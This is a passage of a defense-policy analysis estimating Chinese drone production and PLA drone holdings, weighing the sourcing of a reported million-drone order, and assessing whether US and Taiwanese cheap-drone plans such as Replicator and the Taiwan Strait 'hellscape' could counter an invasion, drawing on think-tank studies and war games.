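| Drones per year, around 2025 | Low | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 1.5 million | 4 million | Putin for 2024; Driscoll in November 2025 |
| Iran | 5,000 | 100,000 | Assumption |
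| Chinese military purchases | left out | 500,000 | Rumored order, spread over two years |
| **Military total** | **1.5 million** | **4.6 million** | |
| Chinese civilian exports | 3.8 million | 3.8 million | First half of 2025, doubled |
| Civilian sales inside China | left out | 900,000 | Growth of the register in 2024 |
| **Total with civilian drones** | **5.3 million** | **9.3 million** | |

If Hegseth meant military drones, the low estimate falls slightly short of "millions" and the high one is easily enough. The true number for mid-2025 was probably above 2 million, because Russian production was growing. If he meant all cheap drones, he was certainly right, but that total includes drones that Chinese companies sold to farmers, film crews and American hobbyists.

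By the high estimate, Russia makes 87 percent of the military drones. It uses up most of them in Ukraine, so its yearly production is much larger than the stock it could use against anyone else. Ukraine's 4 million drones don't belong in the total, though Driscoll's remark could be misread as including them.

The table leaves out exported parts, because a Chinese motor inside a Russian drone would otherwise count twice. But these parts probably matter more to the war than China's finished drones. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military says China has continued to export microelectronics and small turbojet engines that Russia uses in military drones. *China & Taiwan Update, September 15, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-owned firm broke sanctions by supplying Russia with materials for attack drones.

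Ukraine depends on the same suppliers, as Russia Matters' *Chinese Drone Tech Fuels Both Sides of Russia-Ukraine War* (2025) points out. An AFP report on SpaceWar describes a drone fair in Shenzhen in May 2026 where a Russian was shopping for interceptors a few booths away from three Ukrainians. One of the Ukrainians said that China "dominates the whole supply chain", especially certain magnetic parts. China has export controls on parts with both civilian and military uses, but they are hard to enforce when the same motor fits a racing drone and a weapon.

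### What the PLA holds

The US government has not published a total for the PLA's drones. The Pentagon's latest report covers the drones that China displayed or tested in 2024, including:

- the Scorpion B, a twin-engine aircraft with a reported range of 8,500 kilometers
- the CM-502X, a loitering munition
- the WZ-9 Divine Eagle, which the Pentagon calls "semi-operational" after observers saw it at an airbase on the South China Sea
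- the Feyi, which Chinese researchers claim can launch from a submarine and return to it

The Pentagon's 2025 China Military Power Report gives no quantities in its passages on drones and military AI. Erickson notes that this edition concentrates on new developments and leaves out general background, and the Federation of American Scientists titled its commentary *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. The longer editions were not much more helpful on drone numbers. The 2023 edition counted more than 3,150 Chinese military aircraft but explicitly excluded drones.

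The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, publishes *The Military Balance*, a standard yearly inventory of the world's armed forces. It mainly covers larger drones, and it lists many Chinese models without giving the number China has. Some FPV drones fit in a backpack, so analysts cannot count them from satellite photographs.

T2COM (2025), a US Army intelligence paper from the Transformation and Training Command, also gives no total for China's drones. It describes the PLA's inventory as "robust and diverse" and says it could absorb heavy losses. It names several long-range reconnaissance drones, such as the WZ-7 and BZK-005, which could find Taiwanese radars for small one-way attack drones launched from trucks. The paper is more useful for understanding how the PLA might fight than for estimating how many drones it has.

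China has converted more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighter jets into one-way attack drones, according to a Reuters report cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). This is one of the few public numbers. The J-6 is supersonic and weighs several tons, but a simple count would treat it the same as a one-pound quadcopter. A total of PLA drones would therefore be even more misleading than a total of ships.

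Procurement records are an alternative source, because the PLA publishes many of its requests and contract awards. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,560 organizations that won at least one contract, only 338 won two or more. State-owned companies and research institutions with old ties to the PLA still led, but the number of one-time winners suggests that the PLA can draw on a wide range of suppliers.

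These records aren't enough to count China's drones. A contract notice for targeting software doesn't show how many aircraft will use it, and the PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases off public websites. The researchers also selected notices for their connection to AI, so their data might not include a large order for simple FPV drones.

The PLA therefore has at least several hundred large drones, counting the J-6 conversions, and an unknown number of small ones.

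### The million-drone order

Many articles report that China has ordered a million attack drones for delivery by 2026. The earliest source appears to be Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones*, which was published on or before 25 December 2024, when Alpha Defense's *Threat Alarm* (2024) linked to it.

Defence Blog's evidence is a conversation with one unnamed representative of Poly Technologies, a Chinese company. The representative said, "We already have an order for almost a million drones for our government", and added that the company was turning other customers away.

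In that quotation, the representative did not say the drones were for attack, give a delivery date or mention the PLA. Defence Blog added "kamikaze" and "2026" in its own text, though it also said the type of drone was undisclosed. These details may have come from the same conversation, but readers can't check. "Our government" could also include the police, the border guards or civilian agencies.

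There are other reasons for doubt. Defence Blog describes Poly Technologies as a drone manufacturer, but the company is best known as a state-owned arms trader, which would more likely pass such an order to factories than fill it itself. Its representative had a commercial reason to tell a foreign journalist that demand was enormous. Defence Blog cited no second source or contract document.

Others repeated the story without its caveats. Alpha Defense put "China Acquiring 1 million Loitering Munitions" in its headline. In October 2025, DroneXL (2025) stated as fact that China "is ordering a million kamikaze drones", and used this to argue that the Pentagon was moving too slowly. Readers may mistake these repetitions for independent sources.

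Chinese factories could probably handle the order, since Chinese companies export more than a million drones every three months. China could also afford it. At $1,000 each, a million drones would cost $1 billion, or about 0.4 percent of the $231 billion defense budget that China announced for 2024.

But if the PLA were buying attack drones on this scale, outsiders would expect to see it training people to fly them. To use a million FPV drones within a month, at ten per crew per day, it would need about 3,300 crews. In June 2026, a year and a half after the story appeared, the Institute for the Study of War described the PLA's drone force as relatively small and specialized. It judged that the PLA would have to change its buying priorities significantly to produce drones on Ukraine's scale. The PLA could be hiding the training, or planning to use drones that need fewer pilots. Still, the evidence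 for the order is too weak to justify including a million attack drones in any estimate of Chinese forces.

### What Chinese factories could make in a war

The evidence on manufacturing is much stronger. DJI, the Shenzhen company whose camera drones both sides have used in Ukraine, accounts for more than 70 percent of global sales of personal drones, according to Datenna's *Civilian Skies Military Ties* (2026). DJI, a private company, does not publish how many drones it makes, and its market share alone does not give a production figure.

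The best-known estimate of China's capacity is Driscoll's. He told Reuters that China is probably "able to produce" more than double the 4 million drones that Russia and Ukraine each make a year, or more than 8 million. The article does not explain how he arrived at the number, but it is plausible. Exports and domestic sales suggest that Chinese companies already make around 4.7 million civilian drones a year, so they would have to make about 70 percent more to reach 8 million.

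Some outlets also changed this figure when they repeated it. ExecutiveGov wrote that China "likely produces" more than twice as many, which presents capacity as output. Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Expands Drone Buying Plan With Goal of One Million Systems* made it more than double the Russian and Ukrainian figures combined, which would be over 16 million. Neither outlet gave a reason for the change, and both were probably paraphrasing loosely.

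China could also get many drones without building new factories by keeping those it now exports, which averaged about 400,000 a month in the first half of 2026. That is more than the roughly 333,000 a month that Driscoll estimates Russia makes after four years of war.

Both armies in Ukraine have used camera drones to find targets and drop grenades, though a camera drone is not a finished weapon. An FPV attack drone is simpler to build. It needs a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small circuit board to keep it stable. Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier who studied the PLA's drones, attributes their low cost to China's mature industry for parts such as carbon-fiber frames and brushless motors.

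China's lead is largest in drone parts. Russia and Ukraine together make about 8 million drones a year, on Driscoll's figures. If each drone had four motors, and each motor had 14 small magnets, as a common type of FPV motor does, they would need 32 million motors and about 450 million magnets. The International Energy Agency estimates that China makes more than three quarters of the world's batteries and over 90 percent of the strongest permanent magnets. Another country can assemble drones in a warehouse within months, but it would need years to build a magnet industry. One Chinese commentator quoted by ThePrint wrote that the West may find China's drone supply chain harder to replace than chips.

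China's lead in batteries could give it better drones as well as more of them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) describes China as "leaps and bounds ahead" in making batteries and discusses its efforts to store more energy in the same weight, which would let a drone fly farther or carry a larger explosive charge. The Pentagon reports that one Chinese organization expects by 2027 to start small-scale production of solid-state batteries, which are safer and work in more extreme temperatures.

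American restrictions on advanced chips probably would not do much to limit how many drones China can make. According to the Pentagon's report, China is short of high-performance AI chips but is investing heavily in older types. An FPV drone can fly on those older chips.

The harder limits are on turning drones into weapons. Eight million drones carrying one kilogram of explosive each would need 8,000 tons, enough to fill more than a million artillery shells. They would also need safe fuzes, radios that work under jamming and trained operators. China's large arms industry could presumably solve these problems, but it would take time. The figure of 8 million a year therefore applies to a long war, after factories have switched over. In the first weeks, the PLA would fight mainly with the drones it already had.

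### Swarms and autonomy

The number of drones an army has doesn't show how many can find targets by themselves, since even a million drones could each need a pilot. The evidence on how autonomous China's drones are consists mostly of displays, tests and plans.

The most impressive claims are about swarms. In March 2026 state television showed the Atlas system, in which one truck reportedly launches 48 drones and one command vehicle coordinates 96. Chinese sources also say the Jiutian, a large jet drone that carries smaller ones, can coordinate 100. The Institute for the Study of War collected these figures, which are well above Replicator's experience. Aditi Kumar said coordination became much harder for its software at about 30 machines. At the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, uncrewed vehicles and combat aircraft received more attention than tanks or marching troops, according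 to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

Coordinating many drones is much easier when nobody interferes with them. In 2024 a Chinese company flew more than 10,000 light-show drones from a single computer, each following a planned path. A military swarm has to replan when jamming cuts some of its links and when the enemy moves or shoots down some of its drones. Footage of a launch does not show whether the drones can replan, or whether software or a person picks their targets.

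In its latest report, the Pentagon found that the AI features advertised with Chinese military drones were either "aspirational" or "modest". The drones generally still needed a person to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give extensive instructions. This is the best public assessment, but it describes 2024. AI has improved a great deal since, and the report came out three months before the Atlas footage.

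Procurement notices show what the PLA wants. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* reviews thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and finds AI projects in every domain of warfare, many of them intended to combine sensor data and speed up decisions. Such requests, including the Pentagon's own for drone swarms, are weak evidence of a capability, since an army doesn't usually ask companies for something that already works well.

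The PLA is also practicing drone attacks and defenses against them. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #14* (2026) describes footage from January 2026 in which a navy unit playing the enemy flew several attack drones very low at targets at sea. In another exercise, covered by The Cipher Brief, Chinese defenses stopped only 40 percent of the incoming drones, which suggests that at least some PLA exercises are realistic enough for the defenders to fail.

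A study from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute found that every PLA service was investing in drones but had trouble integrating them. According to the study, as quoted by FlightGlobal, readiness could not "be assumed" to advance as fast as the technology.

### What PLA writers argue about

PLA writers disagree about whether cheap drones are the future, and in March 2026 they disagreed in the same newspaper. On 12 March a commentary in *PLA Daily*, the military's official paper, argued that drones do not necessarily make war cheaper and cited expensive American models. Another commentary that day praised Rubikon, Russia's specialist drone organization, without discussing the cheap drones it relies on. The Institute for the Study of War sees these articles as evidence that the PLA is fitting the lessons of Ukraine to its older preference for swarms and large, sophisticated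 aircraft.

Five days later *PLA Daily* published the opposite view, a proposal to win by quantity, with large swarms of cheap drones replacing some expensive weapons, as McCauley (2026) reports in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*. The proposal was based on Lanchester's square law, a formula from 1916. The law assumes that every unit on each side can shoot at any unit on the other, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are still shooting. Under that assumption, a force's strength equals the effectiveness of one unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If 1,000 units fight 500 equally effective ones to the end, about 866 of the larger force survive. The smaller force would need units four times as effective to match the larger one.

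The law fits one-way attack drones poorly because it assumes that surviving units keep shooting, whereas each of these drones is used up in its attack and destroys at most one target. Numbers still help, because they can overwhelm defenses. If a ship can stop 100 drones, 50 get through from a wave of 150 and 200 from a wave of 300. This advantage shrinks if the defender finds a cheap way to stop more drones.

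Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reports that PLA researchers also highlighted how Iran used inexpensive drones to make its enemies fire interceptors that cost far more.

The quantity article insisted that people must still make strategic judgments and respond to surprises. McCauley notes that other PLA writers have questioned how much autonomy the PLA will allow, and he thinks heavy reliance on human control could make its swarms less effective. A *PLA Daily* article of 25 March was more optimistic about software, predicting that AI-driven swarms would overcome current drones' vulnerability to jamming and dependence on satellite links.

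The Institute for the Study of War doubts that the PLA can adapt quickly. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has expelled more than 100 officials from the military since 2022, and about 60 percent of the senior ones came from the operational side, where new ideas about fighting would probably start. An officer who recommends thousands of cheap drones when official policy favors intelligent swarms takes a personal risk. The argument is plausible, but the report relies mainly on published articles, and officers may speak more frankly in private.

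The more recent *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) gives the PLA more credit. It describes the war in Ukraine as a laboratory for China and traces how the PLA turns lessons from the war into training, purchases and changes to its units. The two studies are compatible if the PLA is learning quickly about drones in general but is still slow to accept the cheapest ones.

### Whether the threat is understated or overstated

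The best argument that outsiders underestimate China is its manufacturing capacity. China could redirect 400,000 exported drones a month to its army, and it makes nearly all the magnets for their motors. No other country could do either. A million cheap drones would cost so little compared with China's defense budget that the purchase might never appear in public accounts. China already spends more than the US on military equipment, according to an estimate reported by CBS News. Small drones are also hard for outsiders to count, because the PLA has every reason to hide them and a warehouse full of them looks like any other.

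Those who think the threat is overstated can point out that people have counted civilian drones as weapons, quoted capacity as output, repeated a salesman's remark as an official order and treated air-show prototypes as equipment in service. The 2024 edition of the Pentagon's report also drew heavily on air shows, and officials said little in it about how the drones performed. FlightGlobal noted how little anyone knew about the GJ-11, a stealth drone that China first paraded in 2019. States display weapons partly to frighten their rivals, so parades are an unreliable guide to which weapons work.

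Both arguments are largely correct, because they are about different things. There is good evidence that China could make millions of drones a year, but poor evidence that the PLA already has them. In a war that lasted years, the factories would matter most and the US would be at a serious disadvantage. For a surprise attack, a planner needs to know what the PLA already has in its warehouses, and neither Driscoll's estimate nor the export figures show that.

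### What US officials have published

American officials have mostly described Chinese drones in general terms and have published very few numbers. In its December 2024 report, the Pentagon described a "comprehensive" modernization of China's drones that was quickly closing the gap with US drones, according to DefenseScoop.

Congress requires the Pentagon to write its annual report on China in both classified and unclassified form. The classified version and other intelligence reports may contain estimates of PLA drone stocks. The Pentagon could probably publish a rounded number without exposing its sources, since it already does this for Chinese missiles. Satellites can find missile launchers and large drones on runways, but counting FPV drones would require a spy or an intercepted document, so even a classified estimate could be poor.

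Outsiders can still look for signs that the PLA has moved toward cheap drones in large numbers. The Institute for the Study of War lists more FPV drones in official publications and exercises, large training programs for their operators, and new FPV companies inside ordinary army brigades. The new companies would be especially hard to hide because the PLA would have to change units across the country.

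## Whether cheap drones would offset Chinese forces in a war over Taiwan

Hicks proposed cheap drones to offset China's ships, missiles and people. Drones would do little to stop ballistic missiles, and Chinese soldiers matter only if they can cross the Taiwan Strait. The case for Replicator in a war over Taiwan therefore depends mostly on whether drones could reach and disable enough Chinese ships.

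### The "hellscape" plan

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, told the Washington Post in June 2024 that he wanted to "turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape" and make Chinese forces "utterly miserable for a month" while other American forces got ready. Under the plan, the US would send thousands of aerial drones, drone boats and uncrewed submarines into the strait as soon as the invasion fleet set off, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

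*Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) dates the command's first use of the term "Hellscape" to August 2023, the month Hicks announced Replicator. Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy's 'Hellscape' in Detail* describes Hellscape and Replicator as closely related, since many Replicator systems would suit the plan.

Paparo kept the details classified. The most detailed public version is a proposal for Taiwan's own forces by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, divide the last 80 kilometers of the crossing into four layers:

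- **80 to 40 kilometers from shore:** Long-range attack drones, drone boats, underwater drones and some cruise missiles attack any ship they find. They also make the fleet use up its air-defense missiles.
- **40 to 5 kilometers:** The large ships stop here and launch landing craft. Drones lay mines, and groups of 15 to 20 attack drones hit the landing craft, which have few defenses.
- **The last 5 kilometers:** Taiwanese soldiers can see the landing craft and guide small drones, rockets and missiles at them. A craft moving at 15 knots needs about 11 minutes to cross.
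- **The beach:** Mines and FPV drones pin down the troops who land.

Drones could hinder a landing without sinking ships. A transport with broken radar and radios may be out of action for days, and China has few to spare. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite one estimate that the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, while the Allies landed about 156,000 in Normandy on the first day. Each ship would have to cross several times, so disabling one early would deprive China of several loads.

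Taiwan could not carry out this plan today. Its current sea mines weigh 600 kilograms or more, too much for most drones to carry. Taiwan can make an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a goal of 180,000 by 2028.

### Which drones could reach the fleet

In the table, "ideal" marks the capabilities that Pettyjohn and Campbell want, not those of weapons in service. The C-100's figures come from the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a Harvard study of Replicator. The Switchblade and Altius figures are approximate public ones.

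| Weapon | Range | Payload | Where it could reach the fleet from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPV drone (ideal) | about 5 km | small charge | Taiwan's beaches |
| C-100 quadcopter | over 10 km | up to 5 kg | Taiwan's west coast |
| Long-range drone in Gauntlet II | targets at 5 to 20 km | small warhead | Taiwan's west coast |
| Switchblade 600 | about 40 km | anti-armor warhead | Taiwan's west coast |
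| Underwater drone (ideal) | 100 km | light torpedo | Taiwan's west coast |
| Long-range attack drone (ideal) | at least 300 km | 50 to 100 kg | Anywhere on Taiwan, or Japan's nearest island |
| Altius-600 | up to about 440 km, less when armed | a few kg | Taiwan, Japan's nearest island, ships or aircraft |
| Drone boat (ideal) | 750 km | 180 kg of explosive | Any coast of Taiwan, or barely from Okinawa |

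The Taiwan Strait is about 170 kilometers wide. A Chinese fleet might gather off northwestern Taiwan, roughly 750 kilometers from Okinawa, which has the largest US bases near Taiwan. Those waters are about 2,850 kilometers from Guam, 540 kilometers from the northernmost Philippine islands, and 260 kilometers from Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island.

Most of the drones in the table, including those from the Gauntlets, would therefore have to launch from Taiwan. Drones already on the island could attack landing craft and troops in the last 20 kilometers of the crossing, but any stored on Okinawa would be useless against the fleet.

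The US has one cheap drone with a much longer range. LUCAS, an American copy of the Iranian Shahed, reportedly costs about $35,000 and flies 700 to 800 kilometers, just enough to reach Taiwan from Okinawa. But its payload of about 18 kilograms is well below the 50 to 100 kilograms that Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend for damaging ships.

Ships and aircraft could carry shorter-range drones closer, at some risk to their crews. According to the Belfer Center, China's ground-based air defenses reach up to 556 kilometers from the mainland, and its destroyers can hit aircraft 200 kilometers away.

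Drone boats from Okinawa would also miss the first landing if they left when the Chinese fleet did. At 20 knots, they would need about 20 hours to reach the fleet, while a ship moving at 15 knots could cross the strait in about six. The boats could help against later waves, or they could wait at sea nearby beforehand, where China might find them.

Storing drones on Taiwan before a war would solve much of this. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) recommends that the US consider it, because deliveries under fire would be dangerous and would tie up scarce transport aircraft and ships. It also warns of the "geostrategic risk" of such a sensitive decision. The US could instead sell drones to Taiwan. In 2024 it approved the sale of 291 armed Altius drones and 720 Switchblade 300s, FlightGlobal reported. The Switchblade 300 is a small anti-personnel weapon, so most of that order would do little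 damage to a ship.

Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that the hellscape makes more sense as a plan for Taiwan than for the US. American troops outside Taiwan would need longer-range drones, which cost more, so they would have fewer of them.

### What the war games found

The most encouraging results come from the US Air Force and RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the military. In a 2020 Air Force war game, a swarm of small drones helped defeat a Chinese invasion, according to TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*. The players mostly used the drones to find targets but armed some to hit small ships.

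David Ochmanek of RAND described similar simulations in 2022. In them, about 1,000 drones spread out over Taiwan and the strait, flying at close to airliner speed or faster and looking like F-35 fighters on Chinese radar. The drones find ships and aircraft and draw missiles away from the crewed planes, which attack those targets from farther back.

These games support buying drones, but not the kind the Pentagon is buying in the largest numbers. A fast drone that can pass for an F-35 is very different from a $4,500 drone that flies 20 kilometers. The drones in the 2020 game were also imaginary, so the game could only show how useful they would be if they worked. Ochmanek recalled that referees of a later Air Force game were skeptical of "all the magic" he was assuming.

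Later reports called the 2020 victory "pyrrhic" because American losses were heavy even with the drones. Ochmanek said nobody had solved the problem of Chinese missile attacks on air bases.

The 2024 CNAS study was less encouraging. It used data on drone transfers from 1995 to 2023, case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and a tabletop exercise about Taiwan. It concluded that China was better placed to use drones than the US or Taiwan, because it was nearby and already had a large, varied fleet, and that drones alone would not win the war for the US.

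The exercise was meant to produce new ideas for using drones, so it does not show how often each side would win. The conclusion about distance is solid because anyone can check it on a map, but the one about China's fleet is less certain because little is known about how many drones the PLA has.

In an exercise for a 2025 CNAS report on drone defenses, US forces on a Japanese island and in the Philippines struggled against sustained drone strikes, according to C-UAS Hub. The US would want to launch its own drones from these places, among others.

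The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2023) ran a war game of a 2026 Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. It used the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how fast China could bring troops ashore. China failed to conquer Taiwan in most of the games, but the US and its allies typically lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Long-range anti-ship missiles did much of the damage to the Chinese fleet.

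So the US might be able to stop an invasion without a drone hellscape, but with terrible losses. Drones would be worth having if they reduced those losses or kept up the attack after the missiles ran out, which the Belfer Center says could happen within the first week.

### An illustration: how many drones it would take

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the numbers:

drones needed = hits needed ÷ (chance of arriving × chance of hitting)

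Suppose the defenders want to disable 50 ships. Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that half of all hits land on a ship that another weapon has already hit, and that a drone has a one-in-five chance of disabling a ship that hasn't already been hit. At those rates, the defenders need an average of ten hits for each disabled ship, or 500 in total. A drone "arrives" if it works and reaches the fleet, and "hits" if it then gets past the defenses and strikes a ship.

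| | Hopeful | Pettyjohn and Campbell | Pessimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hits needed | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of arriving | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of hitting | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| **Drones needed** | **1,250** | **2,000** | **about 16,700** |
| Cost at $50,000 each | $63 million | $100 million | $833 million |

The hopeful and pessimistic values are only illustrative, and nobody outside government has good data on how well Chinese ships can stop drones.

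Even the pessimistic total is less than the price of one new American destroyer, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Launching the drones in time would be harder. Ochmanek thinks the US and its allies might have only a week to ten days to defeat an invasion. Launching 16,700 drones in ten days means 1,670 a day, possibly from an island under heavy bombardment.

If "multiple thousands" meant 3,000, Replicator's goal would have been enough in two of the three cases. But this assumes every drone could reach the fleet with a warhead of at least 50 kilograms. Most Replicator systems that officials have identified are unarmed or carry much smaller warheads.

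Drones also compare well with missiles on price. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that 100 drones would disable two or three ships and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles about eight. At $50,000 per drone and $1.4 million per Harpoon, disabling a ship would cost about $2 million with drones and $9 million with Harpoons. On these assumptions, drones are cheaper as long as each costs less than about $220,000. However, a ship hit by a Harpoon is more likely to sink.

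The formula gives every drone the same chance of success, which is unrealistic because a large wave can overwhelm a ship's defenses. The defenders would therefore need fewer drones if they sent them in a few large waves instead of many small ones. However, jamming would make large waves harder to coordinate.

### The case for quantity

Supporters argue that large numbers of drones would cause trouble for China even if most never hit anything. RAND's *Can Cheap Drones Be the Answer to Tensions in the Taiwan Strait?* (2023) draws on simulations by Clint Hinote, an Air Force general. China would have to either ignore the smallest drones, which could then find targets for other weapons, or shoot at them and use up missiles it needed for larger threats.

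*Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments* (Hamilton and Ochmanek, 2020) suggests that the US could keep replacing lost drones faster than China shot them down, until China ran out of interceptors. This only works if both the drones and their launches stay cheap.

Chinese reactions give the argument some support. Many Chinese specialists took the hellscape idea seriously and proposed shipborne lasers, better jamming and attacks on American supply lines. Preparing for thousands of drones leaves planners less time and money for other things. Other reactions were dismissive. Chinese military media called the US a "paper tiger", and a defense ministry spokesman said that advocates of the hellscape should prepare to "burn in hell", according to Easton, who teaches at the US Naval War College.

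Whether the plan deters China is much less clear. Easton thinks the Chinese authorities find it unsettling but are probably not convinced that the US has made it work. Bryan Clark foresaw this problem at the House hearing in 2023.

### The case against relying on it

The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) points out that the war in Ukraine is fought largely on land. Ukrainian pilots can hide a few kilometers from their targets and get new drones by truck. American pilots would be hundreds of kilometers from the strait, and replacement drones would have to cross an ocean.

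The software may not carry over either. Many Ukrainian drones navigate and home in on targets by camera. Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt this would work well over open water, which has few landmarks, and think long-range drones would need a small radar to find ships. The radar would raise the price, so an anti-ship drone will probably never be as cheap as a Ukrainian FPV.

Some lessons from Ukraine would still apply. The Institute for the Study of War's *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* notes that a successful landing would end in ground combat, where small drones have proved effective. That is a good reason for Taiwan's army to buy them, but a weaker reason for American units on Okinawa to do so.

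The Black Sea is a closer comparison, because Ukrainian drone boats have sunk large Russian warships there. But a Chinese invasion fleet would have many more escorts and aircraft than those ships did. The Snake Island Institute's *The Black Sea Blueprint for Taiwan* recommends drone boats to Taiwan but warns that they are not "silver bullets" or a substitute for a conventional navy.

Critics also argue that China could win a contest in cheap drones because it can make many more of them. The 2024 CNAS study treats Ukraine as a warning, since Ukraine often found new uses for drones first, and Russia then copied them and produced more drones. China could also use short-range drones without shipping them anywhere, since the PLA has many small drones that it can launch from the mainland, Stacie Pettyjohn told Wired (Keller, *The Pentagon Is Planning a Drone ‘Hellscape’ to Defend Taiwan*, 2024).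 CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) adds that China could send swarms against American ships from land, sea or air.

China's advantage in drone numbers is a serious problem in a long war, but it matters less in the first days of an invasion. China has to get large ships across the strait, so Taiwan needs enough drones to stop those ships but does not have to match China's number. Chinese drones would still make the ships harder to stop by hunting for Taiwan's launch crews.

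The plan is also of little use if China doesn't invade. The Belfer Center considers a blockade China's most likely strategy, with coast guard ships stopping and inspecting cargo vessels. The US would not want to start a war by sinking the coast guard ships.

According to Brookings, Paparo has stressed that drones are only one part of the modernization that US forces in the region need.

### Jamming and the demand for autonomy

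Chinese jamming would probably cut many drones off from their operators and satellite navigation. The Belfer Center therefore considers fully autonomous weapons necessary for defending Taiwan, but judged they were at least five years from being ready. Its timeline of Replicator ends in December 2024, and AI has improved so much since then that five years may now be too long. But some of the obstacles it lists are not about the quality of AI, such as limited battery power and a shortage of real data on how the PLA would fight.

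Pettyjohn and Campbell propose much simpler software. A drone would fly to the area where the fleet is expected to be, switch on its radar and attack any ship it finds. An underwater drone could count passing ships and wait for a later one, as some mines do. This approach needs no advanced AI, but operators would give up control over which ship gets hit.

Ochmanek is more optimistic about communications. His team studied eight classes of radio and concluded that drones within 10 kilometers of each other could stay in contact even under intense jamming. They could then share what they saw and avoid all attacking the same ship. But he thought people could not remotely pilot hundreds of drones at once, so software would still have to do most of the piloting.

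Directive 3000.09, which does not apply to Taiwan's forces, would require senior review for an American drone that attacked any ship in an area. The small drones for the last 5 kilometers could be exempt as semi-autonomous weapons. The American drones that could reach the strait from farthest away are therefore the most likely to need review.

They are also the most likely to hit the wrong ship. The Belfer Center reports that by 2019 the PLA had access to at least 63 civilian ferries that could carry troops and vehicles. A ferry carrying soldiers is a lawful target, but a simple radar can't distinguish it from a neutral cargo ship of the same size. During an invasion, most neutral ships would probably have left the area, and commanders could limit the weapons' search to a small zone for a few hours. During a blockade, cargo ships would sail among the Chinese vessels, and the Belfer Center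 expects a president would be unlikely to allow fully autonomous weapons there.
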